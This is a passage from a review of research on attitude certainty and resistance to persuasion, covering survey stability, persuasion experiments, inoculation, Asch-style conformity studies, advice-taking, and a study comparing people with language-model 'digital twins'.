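Part of a difference like this could come from careless answers. People who care little about an issue may answer questions about it with less thought, and the resulting noise would look like changes of mind. Suppose two groups have equally stable attitudes, with a true correlation of 0.9 between the first interview and the second. If real differences in attitude account for 90% of the variation in one group's answers, and noise for the rest, the observed correlation will be 0.81. If real differences account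 for only 60% in the other group, its observed correlation will be 0.54. A researcher has to estimate the noise separately, for example by asking several questions on the same issue in each interview.

Importance also affects how much an attitude influences people's judgments. In *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation* (1988), Krosnick re-examined the idea that voters judge presidential candidates mainly on the policies they care about. Earlier studies had found little support for this, but with more suitable methods of analysis, important policy attitudes had more influence on which candidate voters chose. Null results in this field can therefore be due to unsuitable methods of analysis.

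*A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) treats an attitude as a network of separate reactions, and offers an explanation of stability based on the connections between them rather than on a rating of strength. A voter may think a candidate honest and competent, feel hopeful about her and feel no anger towards her. The network is highly connected if these reactions depend closely on one another. If a scandal then damages the belief that the candidate is honest, the voter's other reactions help restore it. In a loosely connected network, that belief can change without the other reactions changing. In a highly connected network, a change could also spread once enough reactions have shifted.

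The study used 18,795 responses about presidential candidates, collected between 1980 and 2012 in a series of surveys called the American National Election Studies. Political interest predicted higher connectivity, and connectivity was strongly related to how stable attitudes were and how much they affected behaviour. However, connectivity in such data is calculated from correlations across many respondents, so it describes a group better than it describes any one voter. Interested voters also follow the news, talk politics with friends and often belong to a party, and any of these could keep their opinions steady.

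The larger problem with stability as a measure of resistance is that researchers don't know how much pressure each attitude faced between interviews. Someone who cares about gun control may hear better counterarguments than other people because they seek out debates, or hardly any because they read only sympathetic newspapers. If their answer stays the same, the panel data can't distinguish between the two cases.

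*Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports 27 experiments in national surveys that changed the form, wording or context of a question for a random part of the sample. Such changes reliably alter answers, and researchers had often assumed that they mainly affect people with weak attitudes. For most kinds of change, however, people whose attitudes were intense, important or certain were not clearly less affected. An exception was the addition of a middle option, which people with weak attitudes were more likely to choose.

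Rewording a question gives people no reason to change their minds, so this result isn't evidence against a link between certainty and resistance to arguments. A person can be sure of what they think about abortion and still hesitate over which of two awkward answers comes closest to it. But the result does limit how widely the word "strong" applies, because an attitude may resist arguments well and still produce different answers when an interviewer rephrases the question.

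### Asking people and timing them

All the ratings so far require people to judge their own attitudes. Bassili (1996), in *Meta-Judgmental versus Operative Indexes of Psychological Attributes*, asked whether such judgments predict as well as operative measures, which researchers derive from how people answer. One operative measure is response time. An interviewer asks, for example, whether the respondent supports hiring quotas for women, and a computer records how long the answer takes. Someone who answers at once presumably has an opinion ready, while someone who hesitates may be forming one on the spot.

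Bassili compared how well the measures predicted stability over time and *pliability*, the readiness to give up an answer after hearing a counterargument. For example, the interviewer might ask a supporter of quotas whether they would still be in favour if it meant turning away a better-qualified man. Bassili concluded that the operative measures were generally the better predictors. However, certainty did well for a self-report. Koriat and Adiv (2011) cite Bassili's study as finding that certainty and response speed were among the best predictors of both stability and pliability.

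Researchers have good reasons to distrust people's views of their own attitudes. Visser and Krosnick found that people believe susceptibility to attitude change declines steadily with age, but that it actually rises again late in life. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Operative and meta-psychological manifestations of attitude accessibility*, argue that an attitude's accessibility and people's own impression of it are separate constructs. Response time is also an imperfect measure of accessibility, because some people answer everything quickly and long questions take longer to understand. Researchers usually compare a person's time on one question with their time on others.

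Koriat and Adiv also suggest why certainty and speed should both predict stability. In their model, people answer by bringing to mind a small sample of considerations and choosing the answer most of them favor, rather than by recalling a stored attitude. They feel more certain when a new sample would be more likely to give the same answer.

Suppose 70% of the considerations someone could think of favour a policy, and they answer a survey question by drawing five at random and going with the majority. They will support the policy about 84% of the time, and their answers on two separate occasions will agree about 73% of the time. If 90% of the considerations are favourable, the two answers will agree about 98% of the time. A person with this more favourable mix will also feel surer, because the five considerations they draw will usually be more one-sided.

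The model also predicts which answers should feel doubtful. The sample is split three to two in 81% of cases when the first person opposes the policy, but in only 37% when the first person supports it, as is usual. Koriat and Adiv found this pattern in their participants, who took longer and were less confident when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one.

If the model is right, certainty predicts stability but doesn't cause it. Both result from how one-sided the person's considerations are. Encouragement that made someone feel surer without giving them new considerations would then leave their later answers as changeable as before. On a metacognitive account, the feeling of being right has effects of its own, so the same encouragement should make later answers less changeable. Ratings and response times can't show which account is correct.

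Koriat and Adiv found the same drop in speed and confidence for answers that went against the majority of participants, even though nobody pressured them to conform. They suggest that people draw their considerations from a largely shared pool, so an unusual answer tends to come from an unusual sample of considerations. This complicates the interpretation of studies in which a majority persuades a lone dissenter, because the dissenter was probably less sure than the others before hearing their answers.

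### People and their digital twins

A language model can imitate survey respondents, so researchers can directly compare attitude change in people and in a model. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, studied *digital twins*, which are language models prompted to answer as a particular person would. Each twin received that person's answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, abilities and economic preferences, which came to about 128,000 characters of text. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. People and twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes and 1,784 different participants.

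Peng and colleagues found that more extreme attitudes changed less in people but more in the twins. Each additional unit of extremity went with 0.04 units less change in people (p = .033) and 0.06 units more in the twins (p = .018). Both slopes are small. Peng and colleagues had not preregistered this analysis, and in a project with so many outcomes a few p-values of this size would turn up by chance.

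They describe the twins' result as consistent with regression to the mean. An extreme answer is often partly due to chance, so the next answer tends to be closer to the middle. A twin whose typical answer on a seven-point scale is 5 will occasionally produce a 7, because the model draws its words at random, and will probably return to 5 when asked again. This seems to be a two-point change in an extreme attitude, although persuasion played no part. Chance affects people's answers in the same way, so their extreme attitudes should look less stable too. People's extreme attitudes nevertheless changed less, which suggests that something else kept them stable.

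The twins were poor copies overall. Their answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.20 on average, against 0.15 for twins given only a person's demographics. Their answers varied less than people's did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the same model without any personal information than to those of the people being imitated (an average distance of 0.175 against 0.252 on a scale from 0 to 1). An extreme answer from a twin is therefore a departure from the model's default, and a drift back toward that default would produce the observed slope.

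This is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it answers for itself, because a twin's extreme answer is a guess about somebody else. Extremity is also different from confidence. The model might give 95% probability to "neutral" for one person and only 30% to "strongly agree" for another, so the neutral answer would have the larger margin. Testing whether margins protect a twin's answers would require its token probabilities or repeated runs.

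The comparison is more useful as a warning against studying human attitude strength with simulated respondents. Peng and colleagues found that twins tend to show an effect when the experiment follows a well-known published design, but sometimes don't show it in a new design. For example, twins strongly preferred default options in a classic test but not in a novel version. If twins with strong attitudes had resisted change as people did, the result might only have reflected what psychologists have written about attitude strength.

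### Other differences between strong and weak attitudes

People who are certain of an attitude usually differ from less certain people in other ways that could explain their resistance. They often know more, so they can answer objections that others can't. Researchers can adjust for knowledge statistically, but only to the extent that they measure it well. If they use a five-question quiz, they will miss much of what people know and attribute some of the effect of that knowledge to certainty.

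Attitudes also differ in their social support. Eaton and colleagues argue that psychologists have paid too little attention to the social sources of attitude strength. Visser and Mirabile (2004) found that people whose friends and family mostly share their view resist persuasion better than people whose friends and family are more divided. People in the first group may feel certain because most people around them agree. They may also hold their position because giving it up would strain those relationships.

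Pooling responses across topics can produce a link between certainty and resistance even if there is none within each topic. Suppose that 100 people give their views on abortion and another 100 on a local zoning rule, and that certainty has no effect on whether people change their minds about either issue after a counterargument. On abortion, 90 people are certain, and 10% of both the certain and the uncertain change their minds. On zoning, 30 are certain, and 40% of both groups change their minds. Taken together, 21 of the 120 certain people change their minds (17.5%), compared with 29 of the 80 uncertain people (36%). The rate is lower among certain people because most of them were discussing abortion, on which fewer people change their minds.

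Comparing people's attitudes on a single topic removes differences between topics, but people still differ in what they know and whom they spend time with. Comparing one person's attitudes across topics removes stable differences between people, such as stubbornness, but reintroduces differences between topics. Doing both is more convincing than doing either alone, though it still can't rule out that a person knows more than usual about the issues they feel sure of.

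People also become more certain when they think they have resisted a strong message, so a certainty rating at the start of a study may partly reflect earlier challenges they resisted. Such a rating could predict resistance very well even if the feeling of certainty contributed nothing. To test whether it contributes, researchers have to randomly assign people to feel more or less certain, while leaving their knowledge, friends and past arguments unchanged.

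## Experiments that change people's certainty or depth of thought

Researchers can make people more certain only indirectly, for example by telling students that most other students share their view. They then test whether these students resist a challenge better than students who were told something different. But this news may affect resistance for reasons other than certainty, so how we interpret each experiment depends on what else the researchers changed.

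### Attitudes formed with more or less thought

People with similar attitudes can differ in how easily they change them. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) compared people high and low in *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Both groups had similar attitudes after reading a message about the safety of a food additive. When they read a message arguing the opposite, those who enjoyed thinking changed their attitudes less. In a second study, the two groups liked an advertised product about equally at first, but two days later the attitudes of those who enjoyed thinking had faded less.

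The elaboration likelihood model explains both results by the amount of thought that went into the first attitude. However, Haugtvedt and Petty measured how much people enjoyed thinking rather than assigning them to think more or less. People who enjoy thinking may also have more practice at arguing, which would help them resist the second message regardless of how they formed their attitude. A stricter test has to make some people think more than others about the first message.

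Wegener, Petty and colleagues (2004), in *Resistance and Persuasion*, describe an experiment by Fabrigar and colleagues that varied how deeply people thought about an opposing message as they read it. Participants first reported their attitudes to building more nuclear power plants, and most were somewhat in favour. They all then read a message against nuclear power. Some believed the plants would be built nearby and read with little distraction. Others believed the plants would be far away and did a listening task while they read. The researchers also varied whether the arguments were strong, mixed or weak.

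Participants who could concentrate wrote more counterarguments and were more affected by the quality of the message than distracted participants were. In both groups, people's first attitude predicted their later one. Among distracted participants, the first attitude had more direct influence, as if they had rejected the message simply because it disagreed with them. Among those who could concentrate, more of the influence came through the thoughts they had while reading. Both processes keep an attitude close to where it started, so a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish them. Wegener and colleagues expect the thoughtful kind of resistance to last longer, but this experiment didn't follow people over time.

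Wegener and colleagues use the same idea to explain the *sleeper effect*, in which people discount a message when they first read it but later move towards its position. For example, a reader may dismiss a well-argued article because a lobbyist wrote it, then remember the arguments and forget the lobbyist. Wegener and colleagues suggest that this happens when people think hard about the arguments but put little effort into discounting them. If this is right, a researcher who measures attitudes immediately after the message will overestimate how well such people resisted it.

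More care doesn't always produce more resistance. Petty, Wegener and White (1998) presented a message from either a likeable or a dislikeable person, and asked some participants not to let anything except the message influence them. This request removed the effect of the source among people who had thought little about the message. People who had thought hard were not influenced by the source to begin with, so the request led them to overcorrect, and they favoured the proposal more when the dislikeable person presented it than when the likeable one did.

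### Gaining and losing certainty by resisting

Tormala and Petty (2002) examined how resisting a persuasive message affects people's certainty in their attitudes. They asked students to read a proposal that would require them to pass a comprehensive exam in their final year to graduate, and to list arguments against it. These students all read the same text, but the researchers told some that it contained the strongest arguments available and others that it contained weak ones. A control group heard about the policy but read an unrelated article. A chapter of *Resistance and Persuasion* by Tormala and Petty describes these experiments.

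| Measure | Control | Message labelled weak | Message labelled strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude, first experiment | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| Certainty, first experiment | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Attitude, second experiment | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Certainty, second experiment | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |
| Correlation between attitude and voting intention, second experiment | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Attitudes did not differ significantly between the groups, so the message had persuaded hardly anyone. But students who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their attitudes than those in the other two groups. They were more certain than students whose message was labelled weak by about 0.95 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. Attitudes predicted voting intentions best in the group whose message was labelled strong.

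The students' counterarguments did not differ in number or quality, so better arguments do not explain the extra certainty. Tormala and Petty suggest that the students inferred their view was probably right because strong arguments had not changed their minds. Resisting weak arguments doesn't support that inference, because someone with a mistaken view could resist them too. In another experiment, certainty rose only among participants whom the researchers had led to believe they had resisted.

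To test whether the added certainty had any effect, the researchers gave students about 15 minutes of an unrelated task and then a second message supporting the same exam policy with new arguments. Students who had resisted the message labelled strong did not change their attitudes significantly. Those who had resisted the message labelled weak changed theirs about as much as the control group did.

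This is good evidence that an earlier challenge can affect the outcome of a later one, but the labels may have changed students' expectations as well as their certainty. A student who believed the first message contained the university's strongest arguments would expect any new ones to be worse, while a student who had read supposedly weak arguments had reason to expect better ones. The second message could then have been less persuasive to the first student even if both were equally certain. Telling everyone that the second message was strong would have reduced this difference.

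In 2004, Tormala and Petty found that resisting a message increased certainty mainly among people who thought carefully about it. One study relied on participants' reports of how much they had thought, and the other on need for cognition. Neither study assigned people to think more or less, so the evidence that careful thought matters is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the labels. In separate experiments on source credibility, also published in 2004, people became more certain after arguing against an expert but not after arguing against someone with little expertise. This fits the idea that people treat a resisted message as a test of their attitude, since an expert's message is a harder test.

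People can also lose certainty while resisting. In an experiment published in 2003, Tormala and Petty had students type counterarguments to the exam proposal into a computer, which gave them false, randomly assigned feedback on how their arguments compared with other students'. Students' attitudes stayed the same, but those who were told that their counterarguments were weak became less certain. Those who received good feedback had started at about 7 on a nine-point certainty scale and did not become less certain. The correlation between students' attitudes and their willingness to make phone calls promoting the policy was 0.42 after good feedback and 0.16 after bad feedback.

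The effect of resistance on certainty also depends on people's reasons for resisting. Tormala and Rucker describe a 2007 study in which students rejected a message because it came from a supporter of a policy that few other students favoured. Students lost certainty if they recognised this and thought it an illegitimate reason. In Rucker and Petty (2004), people who tried and failed to argue against a message became more certain of their new attitude than people who had been persuaded to the same degree without trying to resist, presumably because they had looked for faults and found so few.

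### Inoculation and bolstering

In the 1960s McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as they build up resistance to a virus after a vaccine. The person first meets a weakened attack on a belief and sees that attack refuted, which prepares them for a stronger one. McGuire tested this on truisms, which people accept but have rarely had to defend.

In a 1961 experiment by McGuire and Papageorgis, some participants gave reasons in favour of a belief, while others read arguments against it and refuted them. Two days later, everyone read an attack on the belief. Those who had refuted arguments changed their belief less. Later studies found that this method, called inoculation, also protects people against arguments that the first session did not mention, so it can't work only by supplying ready-made answers. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains supported the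 effect, but found that it weakened when the attack came more than about 13 days after the inoculation.

Inoculation experiments are evidence that preparation causes resistance, but they don't isolate the effect of certainty, because participants also gain practice, a warning that others may attack their belief, and often new information. Tormala and Petty's labelling experiments come closer because everyone who received the message read the same arguments. They also fit more easily with people losing certainty after they resist successfully, which McGuire's account does not predict.

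More recent work tests inoculation against misinformation. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues showed people short videos explaining common manipulation techniques, then asked them to identify manipulative social media posts. Across 29,116 participants, the videos improved recognition by about 5% on average. However, people can recognise manipulation without resisting it. Someone may see that a post exploits fear and still become more worried about the subject.

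McGuire and Papageorgis found that refuting the other side protected beliefs better than *bolstering*, or listing reasons for one's own side. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) compares how these strategies affect certainty. In the first of its two experiments, 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients read three arguments against it, which the researchers described as strong or weak, and then listed their thoughts. A computer told everyone that they had done very well, scoring 9 out of 10. Half were told the score was for supporting their own opinion, and the rest that it was for refuting the message.

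Participants who believed they had refuted the message averaged 7.0 on a nine-point certainty scale if they thought its arguments were strong and 6.1 if they thought them weak, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. Among those who believed they had bolstered their own opinion, the averages were nearly equal, at 6.5 for strong arguments and 6.7 for weak ones. A second experiment, with 287 participants and a different topic, produced the same pattern for certainty and a similar one for intentions to act.

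These experiments support Tormala and Petty's explanation, because the strength of an attack should be informative only to someone who thinks they have refuted it. They also repeat, at a different university, the effect of labelling a message strong or weak. But the researchers measured certainty and intentions, not resistance to a second message, so they did not repeat the result most relevant to this report. And they randomly assigned only the descriptions of what participants had done, not the strategies participants used, so someone told that they had refuted the message might have written mostly reasons for their own side.

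Bolstering could also be safer against a weak attack. People who believed they had refuted supposedly weak arguments were the least certain of the four groups. However, the experiment had no control group that received no message, so it can't show whether refuting weak arguments lowers certainty or just fails to raise it.

### Clarity and correctness

Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) tried to change the two components of certainty separately. They increased clarity by having people express the same attitude repeatedly, and correctness by telling people that most others agreed with them.

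The last experiment followed these manipulations with a message against the participants' position. Clarity and correctness each contributed to resistance, so being clear about their own view helped people resist even if they did not believe that others shared it. This result supports a causal claim, which survey results cannot do. It also suggests that a single question about how sure people are may combine two separate sources of resistance.

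Repeated expression seems an especially clean manipulation because it gives people no new information, but it can change more than how clear their attitudes feel. In a 1982 study by Fazio and colleagues, participants either rated puzzles once or rated them and then copied their ratings onto two more forms. Those who copied their ratings later answered faster, so their attitudes had become more accessible. Tormala and Rucker also cite evidence that repeated expression can make attitudes more extreme. Either change could increase resistance even if the feeling of clarity had no effect of its own. Researchers have since tried a version of repeated expression on language models.

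Telling people that others agree with them can make them feel surer, but independent agreement is also evidence, so it can widen their margin too. Their greater resistance may then be a reasonable response to the evidence rather than an effect of feeling surer.

In *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, DeAngelis (2012) identifies another difference between the groups. Participants told that most students agreed with them could infer that the opposing message represented a minority view, while those told that few students agreed could infer that it represented the majority view. Other research has found majority messages more persuasive on average. The feedback may therefore have changed how persuasive the message was as well as how certain participants were of their attitudes.

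A better test would tell participants how many people agreed with them and then attribute the message to a source unconnected with either group. The agreement would still give participants evidence that their view is right. Researchers could check for this by asking them how likely their view is to be right, separately from how sure they feel, although people may not distinguish the two questions.

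### Crystallization and amplification

In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker test two hypotheses. The *crystallization hypothesis*, which is the usual assumption, is that certainty makes any attitude more resistant to persuasion. The *amplification hypothesis* is that certainty strengthens whatever effect an attitude already has. It predicts that certainty should make one-sided attitudes, which usually resist persuasion, more resistant, and ambivalent attitudes, which usually give way more easily, less resistant.

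People can be certain of an ambivalent attitude. For example, someone can be sure that a job offer has serious advantages and serious drawbacks, and sure that they feel torn about it. They might listen closely to anyone who seems able to settle the question. Someone less sure that they understood the offer might pay less attention to a new argument.

Clarkson and colleagues found in three experiments that, as predicted, certainty strengthened one-sided attitudes and weakened ambivalent ones. *An Amplification Perspective on Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Clarkson, 2009) describes three experiments that tested this hypothesis. In the first, participants received information about a person that was either consistent or a mixture of favourable and unfavourable, which made their attitudes one-sided or ambivalent. The information came from a source of high or low credibility, which made participants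 more or less certain. They then read a persuasive message about the same person.

When the source had been credible, participants who had received consistent information changed their attitudes less, while those who had received mixed information changed them more. The second experiment found the same reversal using reviews of a new department store instead of information about a person. These results contradict the crystallization hypothesis, which predicts that certainty reduces attitude change in both groups.

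Credibility may affect more than certainty, however. Suppose a trusted reviewer praises a store's prices but criticises its service. The reader has good reason to believe both points, so a later message praising the store will agree with something they already accept. If the reviewer seemed unreliable, the reader might have discounted the praise along with the criticism, leaving fewer existing beliefs to support the later message. The later message could therefore change attitudes more after a credible mixed review, even if certainty played no part.

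The third experiment avoided the problem by changing certainty with a task that primed confidence or doubt, rather than by changing the source's credibility. It mainly measured how closely people's attitudes matched their intentions to shop at the store. Greater certainty went with a closer match for one-sided attitudes and a looser one for ambivalent attitudes. This supports amplification in general, but it concerns intentions rather than resistance. In Tormala and Clarkson's summary, the direct evidence that certainty lowers resistance comes from the two experiments that varied credibility.

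Amplification could explain some inconsistent results. If certainty reduced attitude change by one point among people with one-sided attitudes and increased it by one point among an equal number with ambivalent attitudes, a study that combined the two groups would find no overall effect. Findings are also mixed on whether ambivalent attitudes are less stable over time. Luttrell, Petty and Briñol have argued that ambivalence and certainty need to be considered together here too.

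### Persuasion that works on strong attitudes

According to the 2023 review *Attitude Strength*, researchers used to assume that virtually every persuasion technique would work better on weak attitudes. Tormala and Rucker describe several findings that complicate this assumption. One concerns attitudes based on moral values, which usually resist persuasion better than other attitudes. Luttrell and colleagues (2019) gave participants either a moral or a practical argument against their view of recycling. Participants whose view had a moral basis found the moral argument more persuasive than the practical one, while the reverse was true of those whose view had a practical basis.

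This result shows that people can change a moralised attitude when a message addresses its basis. It doesn't by itself show that moralised attitudes change more than others, because the experiment compared two messages given to the same kind of person. Feinberg and Willer's work on *moral reframing* uses the same principle by fitting a political argument to the audience's values. For example, an appeal for environmental protection might stress the purity of nature to one group and the prevention of harm to another.

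Even a newly formed attitude can be easier to change when the attack matches what the attitude is based on. In Fabrigar and Petty (1999), some participants read favourable facts about an imaginary sea creature, the lemphur, while others read a passage designed to make them feel positively towards it. The researchers then tried to change these attitudes with either an unfavourable encyclopedia entry or a vivid account of a lemphur attacking a person. The encyclopedia entry worked better on attitudes based on facts, and the vivid account worked better on those based on feelings. An attitude can therefore seem strong in one experiment and weak in another because the researchers used different kinds of attack.

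Like false feedback about counterarguments, false feedback about the basis of an attitude can change the attitude's influence by changing what people believe about it, without changing their reasons for it. Luttrell and colleagues (2016) gave participants false feedback that one of their attitudes was based on morality or on tradition. Those told that it was based on morality then had intentions that matched the attitude more closely.

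Litt and Tormala (2010) found that people who had made a difficult choice between two options often became more enthusiastic about the one they chose than people who had made an easy choice, but their enthusiasm was more vulnerable to even slight negative feedback. They may have been using the enthusiasm to settle their doubts about the choice, and the feedback may have brought those doubts back. A researcher who measured only how extreme the attitudes were would have wrongly predicted that the people who made the difficult choice would be more resistant.

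### Does certainty itself cause resistance?

DeAngelis argues that researchers often claim certainty causes resistance but cite studies that tested something else. One commonly cited study examined whether false information about a student affected how people graded the student's homework. Another examined conformity when people gave their judgments in front of a small group, and a third examined whether the framing of questions changed people's answers. These studies may be relevant to certainty in a broad sense, but none tested whether certainty about an attitude protects it from an opposing message. Tormala and Rucker's 2025 review still cites the grading and conformity studies for the claim that certainty causes resistance.

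The complaint about these citations is fair, but DeAngelis goes too far in counting only the experiment by Petrocelli and colleagues as a test of certainty and resistance to persuasion. Clarkson and colleagues also manipulated certainty and measured resistance, and found that certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant. Tormala and Petty's second-attack experiment is relevant too, although the labels make its result harder to interpret. The causal claim therefore has some direct support, but most of it comes from a small, overlapping group of researchers, including Tormala, who worked on all three papers.

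DeAngelis also ran an experiment designed to avoid the problem with majority and minority opinion. Barden and Petty (2008) had found that people felt more certain of an attitude after false feedback that they had listed more thoughts about the issue than most others. DeAngelis built on this by trying to make people actually think more. Students spent seven minutes writing about either a possible tuition increase at their university or volunteering, then rated their attitude to the increase and how certain they were of it. At least a week later, half of them read a message in favour of the increase. Of the 199 students who began the study, 160 returned for the second part.

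Writing about tuition did not make students more certain. Those who had done so reported an average certainty of 5.09 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.26 among those who had written about volunteering. DeAngelis suggests that some students may have run out of ideas or thought of points on both sides. Students also took part online, so nobody could check that they spent the full seven minutes thinking. Because certainty did not increase, the experiment could not test whether an increase causes resistance.

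DeAngelis could still test whether the students' own certainty ratings predicted who would resist, as in a correlational study. Attitudes changed by 0.58 points on average with the message and 0.04 points without it. Certainty made no detectable difference to the message's effect, which was an estimated 0.05 points larger for each additional point of certainty (p = .73).

That estimate is imprecise, as the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly -0.24 to 0.34. At the lower end, being two points more certain would reduce the message's effect by about 0.48 points, which is as large as its average effect in the same analysis. The study found no evidence that certainty protects people against the message, but it can't rule out a large protective effect.

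Certainty did predict whether students' attitudes changed at all. Students one point higher in certainty had about half the odds of any change, whether or not they had read the message, so the result concerns stability rather than resistance. The scale may also partly explain it. The average attitude was 2.03 out of 7, the most common answer was 1, and students who opposed the increase more strongly tended to be more certain. A student who gave the lowest rating on every item could easily repeat those ratings and show no change, while a student with a more moderate view would have to reproduce a particular mix.

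*Origins of Attitude Certainty and their Impact on Resistance To Persuasion*, a Wake Forest University thesis, varied how relevant an issue was to people's values and whether the evidence behind their attitude was good or poor. Value relevance affected certainty as expected. But the predicted interaction between value relevance and evidence quality appeared only in how favourable people's thoughts about the message were, not in their certainty or attitude change. Journals are generally less likely to publish results that don't support a prediction, so the published experiments may overstate how reliably certainty protects an attitude against persuasion.

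## Human judgments with a right answer: group pressure, advice and correction

With factual questions, unlike opinions about exams or nuclear power, researchers can ask whether confidence protects right answers more than wrong ones.

### Asch's lines

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 students, each in a group whose other members gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 line comparisons. The students went along with the group on about 37% of those trials, while people judging alone make errors on fewer than 1%. About a quarter of the students never went along with the group.

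Asch also varied the pressure, and reported the results in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), an article for Scientific American. A single opponent changed very few answers. Two opponents led participants to give the wrong answer 13.6% of the time and three opponents 31.8%, but larger majorities added little. An ally who answered correctly cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. Participants could see the lines equally well in all these versions, so the differences must come from the pressure rather than from how clear the right answer was. Some participants still gave way when the lines differed by seven inches, so making the right answer more obvious did not remove the effect completely.

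The interviews show that yielding and doubt did not always go together. Some participants who gave in had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the majority were following the first speaker like sheep, but went along anyway. Many who resisted were confident in their own judgment, though they often had to recover from doubt first. Some resisters came to believe the majority was right but still reported what they saw, because they thought it was their duty.

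Confidence was neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance, although it may have helped. The interviews can't show how much it helped, because they took place after the pressure, and resisting can make people more confident.

### Writing the answer down first

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard argued that Asch's experiments combined two kinds of influence. *Informational* influence leads people to accept another person's answer as evidence about reality, while *normative* influence leads them to conform to others' expectations, whatever they themselves believe.

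Informational influence alone should be strong. Suppose everyone's eyes are right 99% of the time and only two lines are plausible answers. A participant's own view then adds 4.6 to the log-odds of their answer, and three independent observers who disagree subtract 13.8. Deutsch and Gerard wrote that a participant with closed eyes might safely bet his life on the majority. Someone who looks and still disagrees has to doubt that the others are honest, independent or looking at the same thing, and in this experiment that doubt was correct.

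Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with 101 students, each facing three opponents. Some sat with the opponents. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, while lights showed them answers that seemed to come from three other students. Each student judged one series of lines while the lines were visible and another about three seconds or more after the lines had disappeared.

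In some conditions, students wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers. They used a signed sheet to hand in, an unsigned sheet to throw away, or a "Magic Pad" that they wiped clean after each trial. The table gives the average number of errors that matched the group's, out of a possible 12 in each series.

| Setting | Written answer | Lines visible | Lines from memory | Total |
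|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | None | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Face to face | Unsigned sheet | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Face to face | Signed sheet | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | None | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous | Magic Pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous | Unsigned sheet | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous | Signed sheet | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

Writing an answer on paper removed between about two thirds and three quarters of the errors. It gave students no better evidence about the lines, so the protection must have another source. Deutsch and Gerard attribute it to a normative pressure to stand by one's own judgment, which opposes the pressure from the group. Some language models also resist changing an answer that is shown as their own. The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, perhaps because students thought that others could still see it. The Magic Pad,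 which left no record, protected them less. Part of the effect of writing an answer down may be informational, because a written note stops people from misremembering their first impression once they have heard the others' answers.

Certainty also mattered, but the differences were smaller. Across conditions, students averaged 2.60 errors from memory and 2.20 with the lines in view, and 51 of the 90 who filled in a questionnaire said they felt surer when they could see the lines. In most conditions with a sheet of paper, the gap between the two series was small or reversed. Students who did the memory series first also made more errors overall than those who did it second (5.71 against 4.12). They seem to have found it easier to give way when they could see the lines because they had already given way while unsure. Each condition had only 11 to 15 students, so the finer comparisons in the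 table are uncertain.

Asch also held that groups have more influence when a judgment is less clear. But Deutsch and Gerard add that if the task looks equally hard for everyone, a participant has less reason to trust the others, and should follow them only if several unsure people who agree seem more reliable than one.

### Raising the stakes

People who consider an attitude important tend to resist arguments against it. With factual judgments, importance can have the opposite effect. In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (Baron, Vandello and Brunsman, 1996), giving participants more to gain from being accurate reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one.

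Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants saw a photograph of one person and then had to pick that person out of a line-up of four. On 26 trials, two confederates first called out the same wrong number. The researchers told some participants that the task measured eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20, and told others that it was only a pilot study. The easy version showed the photograph for five seconds and the line-up for ten, while the hard version showed them for half a second and one second.

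According to the textbook, participants in the easy version knew the right answer and went along mainly to avoid standing out, which mattered less when money was at stake. In the hard version they were unsure, and those who most wanted to be right used the confederates' answers as information. This explanation fits the results, but the reversal alone doesn't show what participants were thinking. People under more pressure to perform might also have become anxious and lost faith in their memory.

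This is the clearest evidence that importance doesn't always make an answer more resistant to pressure, though attitude research studies a different kind of importance. The prize gave participants a reason to find the right answer, whoever had suggested it, whereas someone who cares about abortion usually favors one side and has a reason to defend it. People who want to be right should be more likely to keep their answer when their evidence is good and to give it up when it is poor, so this kind of importance should make confidence a better predictor of resistance.

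Who earns the reward also seems to matter. In another condition, Deutsch and Gerard told students who answered anonymously that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students averaged 12.47 errors, more than double the 5.92 without the prize. Errors doubled even when the lines were in view. Seven of the 15 students mentioned a sense of obligation to the group, while none in the comparison condition did. The prize rewarded accuracy, but because the students shared it, it also made them feel like members of a team.

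### How much weight people give to advice

A group in Asch's experiment either changes an answer or doesn't. Researchers can measure smaller amounts of influence with the *judge-advisor* design, in which a person answers a question, receives someone else's answer, and then answers again. If the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

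For example, suppose someone guesses that the US constitution was signed in 1750, hears an adviser say 1790, and settles on 1762. They have moved 12 of the 40 years toward the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means splitting the difference, and 1 means adopting the advice fully. The right year is 1787, so the advice reduced their error from 37 years to 25. Splitting the difference would have reduced it to 17.

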